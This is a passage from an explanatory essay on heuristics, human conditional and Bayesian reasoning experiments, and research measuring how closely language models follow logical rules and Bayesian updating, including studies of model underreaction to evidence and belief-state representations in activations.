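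These results concern the worst cases. The lamp example relies on certainties, since the lamp never lights in any other case. Dagum and Luby later proved that fast approximation is possible when every probability in the network is bounded away from 0, as *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities* (Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi) notes. That paper also proves that finding the single most probable explanation of the evidence remains NP-hard in such networks. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij add in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that this problem is easy if the network's connections are sparse in a certain way. They think psychologists who say the brain approximates Bayesian inference should also say which restrictions make that feasible.

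A capable finite mind therefore cannot update exactly on everything it learns. It has to keep to problems whose structure makes exact updating feasible, or accept answers that are sometimes badly wrong, and it can do either in many ways. One doctor might treat all symptoms as independent, a second might rely on the most telling symptom, and a third might compare the patient with a few similar ones. They could be equally accurate on average and still disagree about the next patient.

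A quick method that gives the right answer in familiar cases may be far from the right answer in others, which is a reason to doubt that all three doctors approximate Bayes' rule. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, object to using approximation to explain how minds cope with intractable problems, and would rather revise the account of which problem the mind is solving. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational?*, also rejects the idea that the mind approximates Bayesian rationality, given a reasonable understanding of "approximation".

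### Simple rules that predict well

Some shortcuts look nothing like the calculation they replace. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, describe how an ant measures the area of a possible nest. It runs around inside, laying a scent trail, and then goes away. Later it returns, takes a different path, and judges the area by how often it crosses the old trail. In nests half the size, ants crossed their trails 1.96 times as often.

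A rule called take-the-best is similar. To predict which of two cities has more homeless people per head, you check clues in order of reliability and decide by the first one on which the cities differ. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with American data from the 1980s, in which the best clue was rent control. Los Angeles had it and Chicago did not, so the rule correctly picks Los Angeles. Neither Chicago nor New Orleans had it, so you go on to the next clue, a low vacancy rate, and correctly pick Chicago. The rule wrongly picks New York over Chicago.

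Researchers compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weights every clue and allows for overlaps between them. They used 20 real data sets on subjects such as house prices, obesity and rainfall, with 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 clues each. Each method learned from half of the objects and made predictions about the other half. Regression fitted the first half best, but take-the-best predicted the second half more accurately, using an average of 2.4 clues compared with 7.7 for regression. Tallying, which counts the clues in favour of each object, also predicted better than regression. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that a Bayesian network that took days of computing time beat take-the-best by an average of less than three percentage points.

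To see how ignoring information can help, suppose that 60% of the balls in a very large urn are red. One person estimates the proportion of reds by the proportion in her sample. Another ignores the sample and always says 50%. A third takes a weighted average of their two answers, with the best possible weights for each sample size. Their average squared errors are:

| Balls drawn | Sample proportion | Always 50% | Best blend |
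|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.010 | 0.0083 |
| 24 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0050 |
| 100 | 0.0024 | 0.010 | 0.0019 |

The first person is right on average, but with only five balls her estimates vary a lot between samples, which statisticians call variance. The second person's estimates have no variance, but they are always off by ten percentage points, which is their bias. With samples this small, variance adds more error than bias does, so his estimates are more accurate overall. Regression has the same problem as the first person when it estimates a dozen weights from a few dozen cities.

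In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love proved that two simple rules, tallying and take-the-best, give the same answers as Bayesian inference with infinitely strong priors, while ordinary regression corresponds to having almost no prior. On 20 data sets, models with priors of intermediate strength did better than either extreme. They conclude that it is never best to throw information away, and that simple rules succeed because they happen to suit the environment.

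This correctly describes which answers are most accurate, but using the best blend in the table requires a prior about roughly how far the urn is likely to be from 50%, and counting clues does not. The advantage of simple rules also fades with experience. When Parpart and colleagues predicted house prices, take-the-best beat regression after 20 training cases but lost to it after 100. A mind with far more data than a person, and time to use it, would have less reason to rely on these particular shortcuts.

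People seem to use simple counts. In *The ABC of heuristics* (2026), participants watched the components of a device switch on at various times and judged which ones caused others to switch on. A model based on a few counts matched their judgements at least as well as fully Bayesian models. It used approximate Bayesian computation, which imitates updating without calculating how likely the evidence is. This method simulates what each hypothesis would produce and favours the hypotheses whose results resemble the evidence.

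### Inferences from "if"

In a typical experiment on conditionals, psychologists tell people that if there is a T on a card then there is a 7 on it, add a second premise, and ask what follows. The first column of figures below comes from earlier research cited in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*. The second comes from an eight-question test in *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?* and counts incorrect answers about the two invalid forms as acceptances.

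| Inference from "if A then B" | Earlier research | Eight-question test |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens: A, so B | about 100% | 94% |
| Modus tollens: not B, so not A | about 60% | 59% |
| Affirming the consequent: B, so A | about 75% | 82% |
| Denying the antecedent: not A, so not B | about 55% | 44% |

Modus ponens is the only one of the four that nearly everyone accepts. Modus tollens is just as valid, but people accept it less often than the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Many people may understand "if" as "if and only if", as they might when a parent says "if you tidy your room, you can have an ice cream". All four inferences are valid on that reading, so it does not explain why people accept modus tollens less often. Some psychologists think that people have modus ponens as a basic rule but must reach "not A" indirectly, by supposing "A", inferring "B", and noticing the conflict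 with "not B". Others think that people start by picturing a card with both a T and a 7, and need effort to picture any other kind. Modus ponens should be easy on both accounts, so we cannot tell from its popularity whether it is a basic rule.

People can also refuse modus ponens. In 1989 the psychologist Ruth Byrne told participants that if a student has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to write. About 96% concluded that she will study late. When Byrne added "if the library stays open, she will study late", only 38% did. Adding "if she has textbooks to read, she will study late" instead made no difference.

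Byrne used this result against the view that people have a mental rule for modus ponens. Its defenders had argued that people have no rules for the fallacies, because people stop committing them when given suitable extra information. Byrne said that, by the same reasoning, people have no rule for modus ponens either.

The usual reply is that the extra sentence made people doubt the first conditional. If the library may be shut, it is no longer true that she will study there whenever she has an essay. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that the library is open should be at most about 60% confident that she will study late in it, and modus ponens does not make a conclusion certain when a premise is doubtful. People also accept inferences less readily when a conditional is implausible from the start. In *Specificity effects in reasoning with counterintuitive and arbitrary conditionals*,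 people rated their acceptance of inferences from 1 to 7. The average rating for modus ponens and affirming the consequent together was 5.25 with intuitive conditionals and 3.73 with counterintuitive ones.

The reply is convincing because the library's opening hours matter as it predicts, while the textbooks do not. It doesn't settle whether people have a mental rule, but it removes Byrne's reason for denying that they do.

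### Choosing evidence

Peter Wason devised a harder test in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the participant must say which cards to turn over to test this rule: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. In early experiments with 128 people, about 4% chose exactly those two cards. Nearly half chose E and 4, and a third chose E alone.

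Most people use modus ponens here, turning over the E because they know what the rule requires on the back. They overlook the 7, which they need to check because of modus tollens. They do much better with some other rules. In an American experiment from 1982, the cards stood for people in a bar, and the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. None of the participants solved a version with letters and numbers, but about three quarters correctly checked the beer drinker and the underage person.

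Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that choosing E and 4 is sensible if people treat the task as an ordinary search for evidence. Suppose you suspect that a stall's oysters make everyone who eats them ill. Of 1,000 people at a fair, 50 ate the oysters, and 5% of people fall ill anyway. About half of the ill people ate oysters if you are right, but only 5% did if the oysters are harmless. So finding one ill person who ate them multiplies the odds in favour of your suspicion by about ten. Asking people who are well could refute your suspicion, but at least 95% of them will say they had no oysters, which barely changes the odds. When "A" and "B" are both rare, checking a "B" is usually more informative than checking a "not B".

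On this view, people who fail Wason's logical test are following a roughly Bayesian policy that serves them well elsewhere. Their answer is still wrong, because Wason asked about four particular cards, and turning over the 4 cannot show that the rule is false. But this example shows that minds can differ from the logical norm on a task without being generally poor at finding things out.

### Neglecting base rates

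Psychologists have also tested statistical updating. In a 1973 study, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people short descriptions of men and asked how likely each man was to be an engineer. One group was told that the descriptions came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other that the pool had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The first group's answers averaged about 50%, and the second group's about 55%. However strong the evidence in the descriptions was, the second group's odds should have been more than five times the first group's. If 50% was right for the first group, the second should have said about 84%.

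People do better when they get the same information as counts instead of percentages, such as the 1,000 women in the screening example. In experiments published in 1995, Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that this change raised the share of Bayesian answers from 16% to 46%. A 2017 review that pooled many such studies found that the share typically rose from 4% to 24%.

Counts help because they already include the base rate, so people don't have to remember to multiply by it. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the format and the arithmetic. But even with counts, about three quarters of the people in the pooled studies got the answer wrong. If a capable mind had to update exactly on explicit figures, most people would not have one.

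### Whether abler people follow the norms more closely

If capability depends on these norms, people who are better at thinking in general should follow them more closely. Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested this in the 1990s by comparing university students' reasoning with their scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. The correlation was between 0.4 and 0.5 for judging whether arguments were valid, about 0.4 for Wason's task with abstract rules, and about 0.35 for statistical problems. With a correlation of 0.4, the student with the higher SAT score in a randomly chosen pair will also do better on the other task about 63% of the time, assuming that both sets of scores follow a bell curve.

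Other biases hardly varied with ability. In one experiment, American students read about a car that was far more likely than an ordinary family car to kill people in other vehicles. More than three quarters thought the United States should ban the car when it was German, but only about half thought Germany should ban an American car with the same record. Students with high SAT scores were about as biased as the rest. Anchoring, where an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it, was also nearly independent of ability.

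Stanovich and West attribute the difference to how clearly each problem shows what people need to do. Wason's task is obviously a puzzle, so a clever student can concentrate on the logic. A student who reads only about the German car has no reason to suspect that nationality is affecting her answer, so her intelligence does not help her correct for it.

These results support the idea that more able people follow explicit rules of logic and probability better when they know a task calls for them. The results cannot show much about modus ponens, because nearly every student accepts it, which leaves little variation for ability to explain. The students were also all humans with similar brains and schooling, so we cannot infer from a correlation among them how a very different mind would become capable.

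### Reasoning from a stranger's premises

The experiments described so far involved people with years of schooling. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed farmers in Central Asia, many of whom had never been to school. He told them that in the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north and always has snow. Then he asked what colour the bears there are. One man answered that he had seen only a black bear and did not talk about what he had not seen. When Luria pressed him to go by the words alone, he said that only somebody who had been there could answer. Farmers with a little schooling usually gave the expected answer.

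The farmer Luria interviewed may have understood what followed from the premises and declined to vouch for it because he had no reason to trust them. Luria concluded instead that people without schooling reason from experience and have not yet acquired the ability to draw conclusions from premises alone. In the 1970s the psychologist Sylvia Scribner discussed a similar interview in Liberia. A farmer there would not use the interviewer's conditional to say whether a certain Mr Smith belonged to the Kpelle people, but he did reason with a conditional about his own knowledge. He said that if he knew the man he could answer, but he did not know him and so could not. Taken literally, this denies the antecedent, but he evidently meant that he could answer only if he knew the man, and his conclusion follows from that by modus tollens.

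A later experiment supports this reading. Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris gave unfamiliar premises to adults in Brazil who had little or no schooling. The adults reasoned from the premises more often when the researchers presented them as facts about a distant planet, where personal experience was irrelevant. The make-believe setting is very unlikely to have given the adults the ability to reason this way, so they probably already had it.

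Schooling seems to teach people to take a stranger's sentences as given and work out what follows. The interviews are therefore evidence that this practice varies between cultures, but not that any group accepts both a conditional and its "if" part and still sees no reason to believe the "then" part.

### Natural selection

If people everywhere do share the habit, evolution might explain why. Suppose one of our ancestors believes that if a berry is red, it is poisonous. If she finds a red berry and doesn't infer that it is poisonous, she may eat it and die. If she finds a white berry and infers that it is safe, she is denying the antecedent, and she may also die, since white berries can be poisonous too. Ancestors with more reliable habits of inference would have left more descendants, so those habits would have spread.

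Natural selection could favor reasoning by modus ponens even though the rule is valid however the world happens to be. Some philosophers have argued that no explanation of this kind could work even in principle, because our ancestors could not have lived in an environment where the rule failed, and so its validity seems to have made no difference to anyone's survival. But selection only requires that creatures differ in how they reason, and that those who reason in ways that lead from truths to falsehoods are less likely to survive as a result.

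Another objection is that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. A hare that takes every rustle for a fox is usually wrong but may live longer than one that waits to be sure. This objection is serious for beliefs about a single subject, but less so for a rule of inference that applies to every subject, because some of the errors from a faulty rule would be dangerous.

Schechter concluded in 2013 that the supposed objections of principle give no general reason to think that evolution cannot explain our reliability about logic. This leaves open how much evolution does explain. About half of the people in the experiments still deny the antecedent when the subject is letters and numbers, so selection against that mistake cannot have been very thorough. Leda Cosmides proposed in the 1980s that evolution gave people specialised ways of detecting cheats, rather than a general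 logic, which would explain why they do so well with the drinking rule. But this skill would not explain why nearly everyone uses modus ponens on a card with a T on it. Either evolution supplied a more general ability, or people acquire one as they learn to talk.

Natural selection could also have acted only on the conclusions our ancestors reached and the time and effort it took to reach them. An ancestor who avoided a poisonous red berry by ruling out possibilities would have lived as long as one who used modus ponens, if she reasoned as quickly.

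## How current AI systems infer and update

A large language model is a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its makers train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. They do not write modus ponens or Bayes' rule into it, so a model that uses either has picked it up because it helped to predict text or earned rewards in later training. Language models are therefore useful for studying whether capable systems converge on these habits. But the training text comes from people who already have the habits, so the models may only be copying human reasoning.

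### Judging conditional arguments

Perfect accuracy on modus ponens would be weak evidence that a model understands conditionals. Suppose a model has to judge whether arguments from "if A then B" are valid, and it follows one of these crude policies:

| Policy | Modus ponens | Modus tollens | Affirming the consequent | Denying the antecedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call every argument valid | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
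| Call it valid if the second premise has no "not" | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Call it valid if the second premise is about A | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

Each policy is always right about modus ponens but scores only 50% on a test with equal numbers of the four forms. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) describes a test of 10,720 arguments, half of them valid, that makes such shortcuts even harder to use. Half of the items use conditionals of the form "if A then not B". Modus tollens then combines a conditional such as "if it is Sunday, the library is not open" with the premise "the library is open", so a model can't identify the form from the word "not".

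Some widely used models from 2024 accepted fallacies. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama 3 models judged a version of denying the antecedent valid, even with worked examples in the prompt. Another argument also caused errors: if you want to drive a car, it is obligatory to have a driver's licence; you do not want to drive a car; so it is not obligatory to have a driver's licence. The conclusion sounds right because we know that only drivers need licences, but the premises do not include that fact. In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found that language models, like people, judge arguments partly by whether the conclusion is believable, which psychologists call a content effect.

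Some errors on such tests are debatable. The same benchmark includes the conditional that if you are invited to a wedding, it is customary to bring a gift. It classifies the inference from "it is not customary to bring a gift" to "you are not invited" as valid. But "customary" in the conditional means customary for wedding guests, and someone could read the second premise more broadly. This kind of shift in meaning also explains McGee's election, and a model that does not accept the inference may still understand English well.

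Calling an argument valid is also different from drawing its conclusion, as Carroll's Tortoise demonstrated. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to testing the habit of drawing conclusions, because it gives models premises and asks what, if anything, follows. It uses problems for which a psychological theory predicts that people will reach a fallacious answer. For example, suppose that either the library and the café are both open, or the museum and the cinema are both open. Suppose also that the library is open. Many people would conclude that the café is open too, but it could be closed if the museum and the cinema are both open.

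Since 2024, developers have also trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Such a model can work through modus tollens in the indirect way that some psychologists attribute to people. It can also expose a fallacy by describing a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. GPT-4o and the Llama 3 models had no such training, so their mistakes are poor evidence of how the reasoning models of 2026 reason.

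### Where a language model could update

Training changes a model's parameters, while a prompt changes its predictions without changing its parameters. Either could in principle count as updating. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argued that Bayesian updating does not yet apply to many language models, because they have no senses to supply evidence and because further training by engineers is not a rational process for the model itself. The point about training resembles the distinction between persuading a thinker and operating on one. The point about senses is less convincing, since a prompt can report evidence and we can measure how the model's probabilities change in response.

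*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) accepts that trained models can approximate Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks, but denies that this makes training itself a form of Bayesian updating. Training did do something similar in a toy setting, however. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained models from scratch on an artificial language that could only describe the order of 200 objects. The models' credences were incoherent even when the training texts were consistent. Further training on the models' own generated text made the credences more coherent. When the researchers introduced new evidence, this further training also helped the models adjust their other credences roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

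### Comparing the size of each change with Bayes' theorem

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's probabilities change when evidence is added to a prompt. For novelists, one of their ten topics, they measured the probabilities a model assigned to "Jane Austen" and "Charles Dickens" as ways of finishing "My favourite author is", before and after adding a sentence such as "I prefer reading subtle irony." Separately, they measured the probability the model assigned to that sentence after each author's name.

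Suppose the model at first finds the two authors equally probable, and finds the sentence about irony four times as probable after "Austen" as after "Dickens". By Bayes' theorem, reading the sentence should then move the odds on Austen from 1:1 to 4:1. The researchers compared two quantities:

expected change = log [P(sentence given Austen) / P(sentence given Dickens)]

observed change = log (odds on Austen after the sentence) − log (odds before it)

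In the example, the expected change is log 4. If the odds only double, the observed change is log 2, half as large.

A language model could fail this test, because nothing in how it works forces the two quantities to agree. One comes from text that gives the author before the evidence, and the other from text that gives the evidence first. The researchers also measured the model's opinion about the evidence separately, rather than assuming whatever opinion would make its reaction Bayesian.

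Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed changes across 6,460 combinations of topic, pair of answers, evidence and earlier conversation. They also report the gradient, the average observed change per unit of expected change, which would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian. The table covers a smaller and a larger model from each of five families.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Gradient | Changes in the right direction |
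|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 | 64% and 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 | 64% and 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 | 70% and 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 | 74% and 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 | 74% and 76% |

In every family, the larger model has the higher coefficient, but every model underreacts. With a gradient of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by ten multiplies them by about three. The agent that took the square root of each forecaster's probability underreacted by almost the same amount, and it still had a good guarantee of low regret. It would also have a coefficient of 1, because a correlation ignores the overall size of the changes. The coefficient therefore measures whether a model reacts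 more strongly to stronger evidence, but only the gradient can show if the reaction is strong enough.

Part of the underreaction may come from the measurement. The probability of a long sentence depends on its exact wording as well as its content, which adds noise to the expected changes, and such noise lowers the gradient. Imran and colleagues did find a lower gradient for less probable sentences, though they do not claim to have explained the underreaction. They tested only models without the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

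### Teaching a model to imitate a Bayesian

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests how models learn from a simulated customer's choices. In each of five rounds, the model guesses which of three flights the customer will pick and is then told the answer. The flights differ in price, duration, number of stops and departure time, and the customer has one of 624 possible sets of preferences. The paper compares the models with a program that initially treats all 624 sets as equally likely and updates exactly by Bayes' rule.

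The program's accuracy on new flights rose from 58% after the first round to 81% after the fifth. The 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 stayed at 37%, just above the 33% it would get by picking at random. Human volunteers improved from 39% to 47%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help much, and neither did extending the task to 30 rounds. The researchers did not test models trained to reason at length.

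They then trained three of the smaller models further, in two ways. Some copies practised on conversations in which the assistant always gave the correct answer. Others practised on conversations in which the assistant was the Bayesian program, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. All the training was about flights, but the researchers also tested the models on hotels and on real products from online shops. Gemma's accuracy after the last round was:

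| Task | No further training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Online shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The other two models showed the same order on every task, though for one of them the Bayesian's guesses beat the correct answers by only three points in online shopping.

A model learns more from the Bayesian's guesses, even when they are wrong, than from the right answers. The right answer in an early round depends on preferences that nobody could know yet, so a model cannot learn a general way of finding it. The Bayesian's guess depends only on what the customer has already chosen, so a model can learn the method behind it and apply that method to hotels and shirts too.

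The small models could write fluent English before they had the habit of updating, so fluency does not guarantee the habit. They later acquired something close to it from examples, without being told the rule. Their learning was more like Harry's drills with his coach than the explanation the gynaecologists heard.

### Whether a model's credence drifts predictably

A Bayesian's possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the prior, as in the radio forecast example. So a Bayesian cannot expect to be more confident in a claim tomorrow than today, because anyone who expected that should already be more confident. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

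*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used this to look for confirmation bias in six models from 2024 and 2025. The models reasoned about forecasting questions, contested opinions from an internet forum, and whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. Another model read each step of the reasoning and estimated how confident the first model seemed. Its estimates correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human judges.

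The score is the slope of a line fitted to changes in credence plotted against starting credence. A score of 0 means the starting credence does not predict the change. A positive score means credences that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.076 on forecasting questions. At that score, the gap between a credence that starts at 0.8 and one that starts at 0.3 would grow by about 0.04 on average with each step of reasoning.

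When models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for scientific papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall. But when two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from 0.

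A positive score does not prove that anyone has broken Bayes' rule. The martingale property holds for an agent's own expectations, and those can be wrong. For example, an underconfident forecaster might give a credence of 0.6 to each of a hundred claims, 75 of which are true, and then see conclusive evidence on each. The average credence would rise to 0.75, in the direction the forecaster already leaned, even though every update was correct. But drift of that kind should make forecasts more accurate. In the study by He and colleagues, scores further from 0 were associated with less accurate forecasts, which suggests that the models were mostly reinforcing their initial opinions. The study did not find this relationship for judgments of scientific papers, where the answer treated as correct is a committee's decision.

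The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same base as its ordinary model V3, so comparing their results gives some evidence about the effect of training a model to reason at length. R1's score was closer to 0 in all nine settings where the models reasoned alone. With no special instructions, for example, R1 scored 0.021 for forecasting and 0.050 for contested opinions, while V3 scored 0.034 and 0.116. A single pair of models can't establish a general effect, and He and colleagues say they have not studied it systematically.

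### What accurate forecasts show

Forecasting tournaments score people and AI systems on how close their probabilities come to what happens. A good score shows that a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, but a forecaster can be accurate without updating. Suppose 5% of a contest's questions turn out "yes". A forecaster who always answers 5%, and never reads the news, has an average Brier score of 0.0475, where lower is better. On harder questions, a forecaster who correctly moves from 0.5 to 0.7 after studying the evidence has an average score of 0.21. Giving everyone the same questions makes the comparison fair, but a contestant can still win with a good prior.

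When Qiu and colleagues replaced the simulated customers with real people, the models without extra training did well after one round but did not improve further. The researchers think this is because most people want similar things from a flight, such as a low price, so the models could guess well without learning anything about each customer.

It is harder to tell whether an accurate forecaster is updating if she rereads everything each morning and forgets yesterday's answer. Her credences may change from day to day exactly as Bayes' rule requires, even though she never revises an old credence. To find out whether forecasters respond correctly to evidence, we need their credences before and after a particular report and an independent measure of how strong they take the report to be, and a final ranking includes neither.

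### Whether long reasoning gives consistent answers

An ideal Bayesian gives the same answer every time it faces the same question with the same evidence. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems do too. They gave each question to a model at least 30 times and divided its errors into bias (a consistent error) and variance (disagreement between attempts). They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so a model that makes the same error every time has an error-incoherence of 0. This measure is unrelated to coherence in the sense of obeying the laws of probability.

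One study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, none of them among the strongest models of late 2026. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about how an AI should behave. On all of these tasks, the models' errors were less consistent on questions that took more reasoning or more actions.

Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They split each model's attempts into those longer and those shorter than its median for that question. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts disagreed with each other more. One plausible reason is that a longer chain of reasoning has more steps that can go wrong, as in the twenty-step argument whose steps were each 95% reliable. Hägele and colleagues note that variance tends to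 accumulate unless something corrects it.

Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy general knowledge questions. On the hardest ones, their errors were as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. The measure itself may explain part of this result. For a single pass-or-fail test that a model passes on a fraction p of its attempts, the total error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is p. A model that goes from always failing a test to passing it half the time has improved, but its error-incoherence rises from 0 to 0.5. The formula is exact only for the programming tasks, but the multiple-choice measure can behave in a similar way. The result about long attempts is harder to explain this way, because the two groups were about equally accurate.

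The models' inconsistency depends partly on how people use them. Averaging the answers from several attempts reduced o4-mini's variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, as statistical theory predicts, though an agent acting in the world often cannot undo an action and try again. Allowing more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

### Traces of a Bayesian observer inside the models

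When a language model reads text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can search these activations for signs of the beliefs a Bayesian would have. To know what those beliefs would be, they need text generated by a process they understand completely.

Suppose a woman behind a screen draws balls from one of two urns, calling out each ball's colour and then putting it back. In the first urn 90% of the balls are red, in the second 30% are, and the rest are white. After every draw there is a 10% chance that she switches urns. An observer who knows all this starts with a credence of 0.5 that she is using the first urn. When she calls "red", the credence rises to 0.75 by Bayes' rule, then drops to 0.70 to allow for a possible switch. If she then calls "white", it falls to 0.25, then rises to 0.30 after the same adjustment. The sequence "red,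 red" would have led to 0.80 and "white, red" to 0.44, so the observer's credence depends on more than the last colour.

A process like this, in which a hidden state changes over time and affects what we see, is called a hidden Markov model, and the observer's credences about the hidden state are called the belief state. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict symbols from a process with three hidden states. Because credences in the three states add up to 1, each set of credences can be plotted as a point on a flat triangle. The points a Bayesian observer could reach in this process form a fractal pattern. The researchers found nearly the same pattern in the network using only weighted sums of its activations.

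That network was trained only on output from the process. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same thing in six ordinary language models with up to 9 billion parameters, including recent ones such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Each language model received 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models and no further training, so it had to infer the process from those letters. At the best layer, weighted sums of the activations captured between 83% and 99% of the variation in the Bayesian observer's credences.

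For most of the 40 processes, the activations contained information about the belief state beyond the next-letter probabilities, which a model needs anyway. In these processes, different belief states can give the same next-letter probabilities. We could not test for the extra information in the example with two urns, because the chance of red and the credence in the first urn determine each other. But suppose we add a third urn that also has 30% red balls but that the woman leaves much sooner. Two observers could then agree on the chance that the next ball is red while disagreeing about which urn it will come from.

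Balcells and colleagues also changed the activations directly. When the researchers replaced the part that carried the belief state with a suitable substitute, predictions stayed about as good. When the substitute represented an unrelated belief, predictions became much worse. So the models seem to use this information, but they do not use it fully. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 typically predicted only as accurately as a rule based on the last four or five letters. The researchers had also chosen processes that the models could predict well, and some results were weaker or absent in the smallest model.

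Strings of random letters differ greatly from ordinary language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses more realistic text, with an eight-state process hidden in it. A model trained on that text had a noisier version of the ideal observer's belief state. Nobody can compute the ideal observer's credences for text written by people, because the process behind it is unknown. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches large models for similar patterns without relying on a known process, but acknowledges that there is no way yet to confirm that such patterns are beliefs.

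The flight task uses ordinary sentences but still has an exact Bayesian solution. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the Gemma models from that experiment. The copy trained on the Bayesian program's guesses made the same recommendation as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on correct answers. The researchers could estimate the program's credences about the customer from middle-layer activations in both copies, but more accurately in the one trained on the program's guesses.

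To test whether these credences affected the recommendations, the researchers altered the activations to resemble those produced by, for example, a customer who strongly prefers cheap flights. The Bayesian-trained copy then correctly changed or kept its recommendation 77% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The copy trained on correct answers did so 52% of the time. It contained some of the right information about the customer but apparently made little use of it. When the researchers extracted that information and used it to calculate the best flight, their result matched the Bayesian program's 78% of the time, nine percentage points more than the copy's own recommendations did.

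They also asked how the Bayesian-trained copy forms its beliefs about the customer. It could revise them after each round or work them out from all the rounds at once, and Bayes' rule gives the same answer either way. When the researchers blocked the flow of information needed for looking back over the rounds, agreement with the Bayesian program fell from 84% to 56%. When they instead blocked the flow needed for revising step by step, it fell to 68%. The model therefore seems to rely more on rereading earlier rounds than on carrying a posterior forward. Its credences are roughly those that updating would produce, but it is less clear that it habitually reaches each one by revising the previous one.

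### How closely the habits track capability

Imran and colleagues found the strongest correlation, 0.91 between the coefficient and the logarithm of the number of parameters, so size accounts for about 82% of the variation in the coefficient among their models. The coefficient also rose significantly with scores on four of six standard benchmarks, including tests of advanced science and mathematics. Other factors also matter, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had a higher coefficient than the older 12-billion-parameter Pythia. In the flight task, larger versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen learned more than smaller versions of the same model. Over the five rounds, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 improved by 13 points, while the smallest Llama 3 improved by only 2.

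The link between capability and Bayesian updating is looser across model families. GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro were among the best models available at the time of Qiu and colleagues' experiment, yet they improved by only 2 and 6 points. A 2023 study by Lukas Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 was no more consistent with Bayes' rule than the weaker GPT-3.5, although it was more consistent in other ways. Imran and colleagues suspect that the choice of measure explains this result. Fluri and colleagues penalised the size of each error, and by that standard a model that gives every token the same probability would be a perfect Bayesian. The objection is fair, but a correlation has the opposite fault, because it can be high however much a model underreacts to evidence. More capable models respond to evidence in a more Bayesian pattern, but there is much weaker evidence that they get the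 size of each change right.

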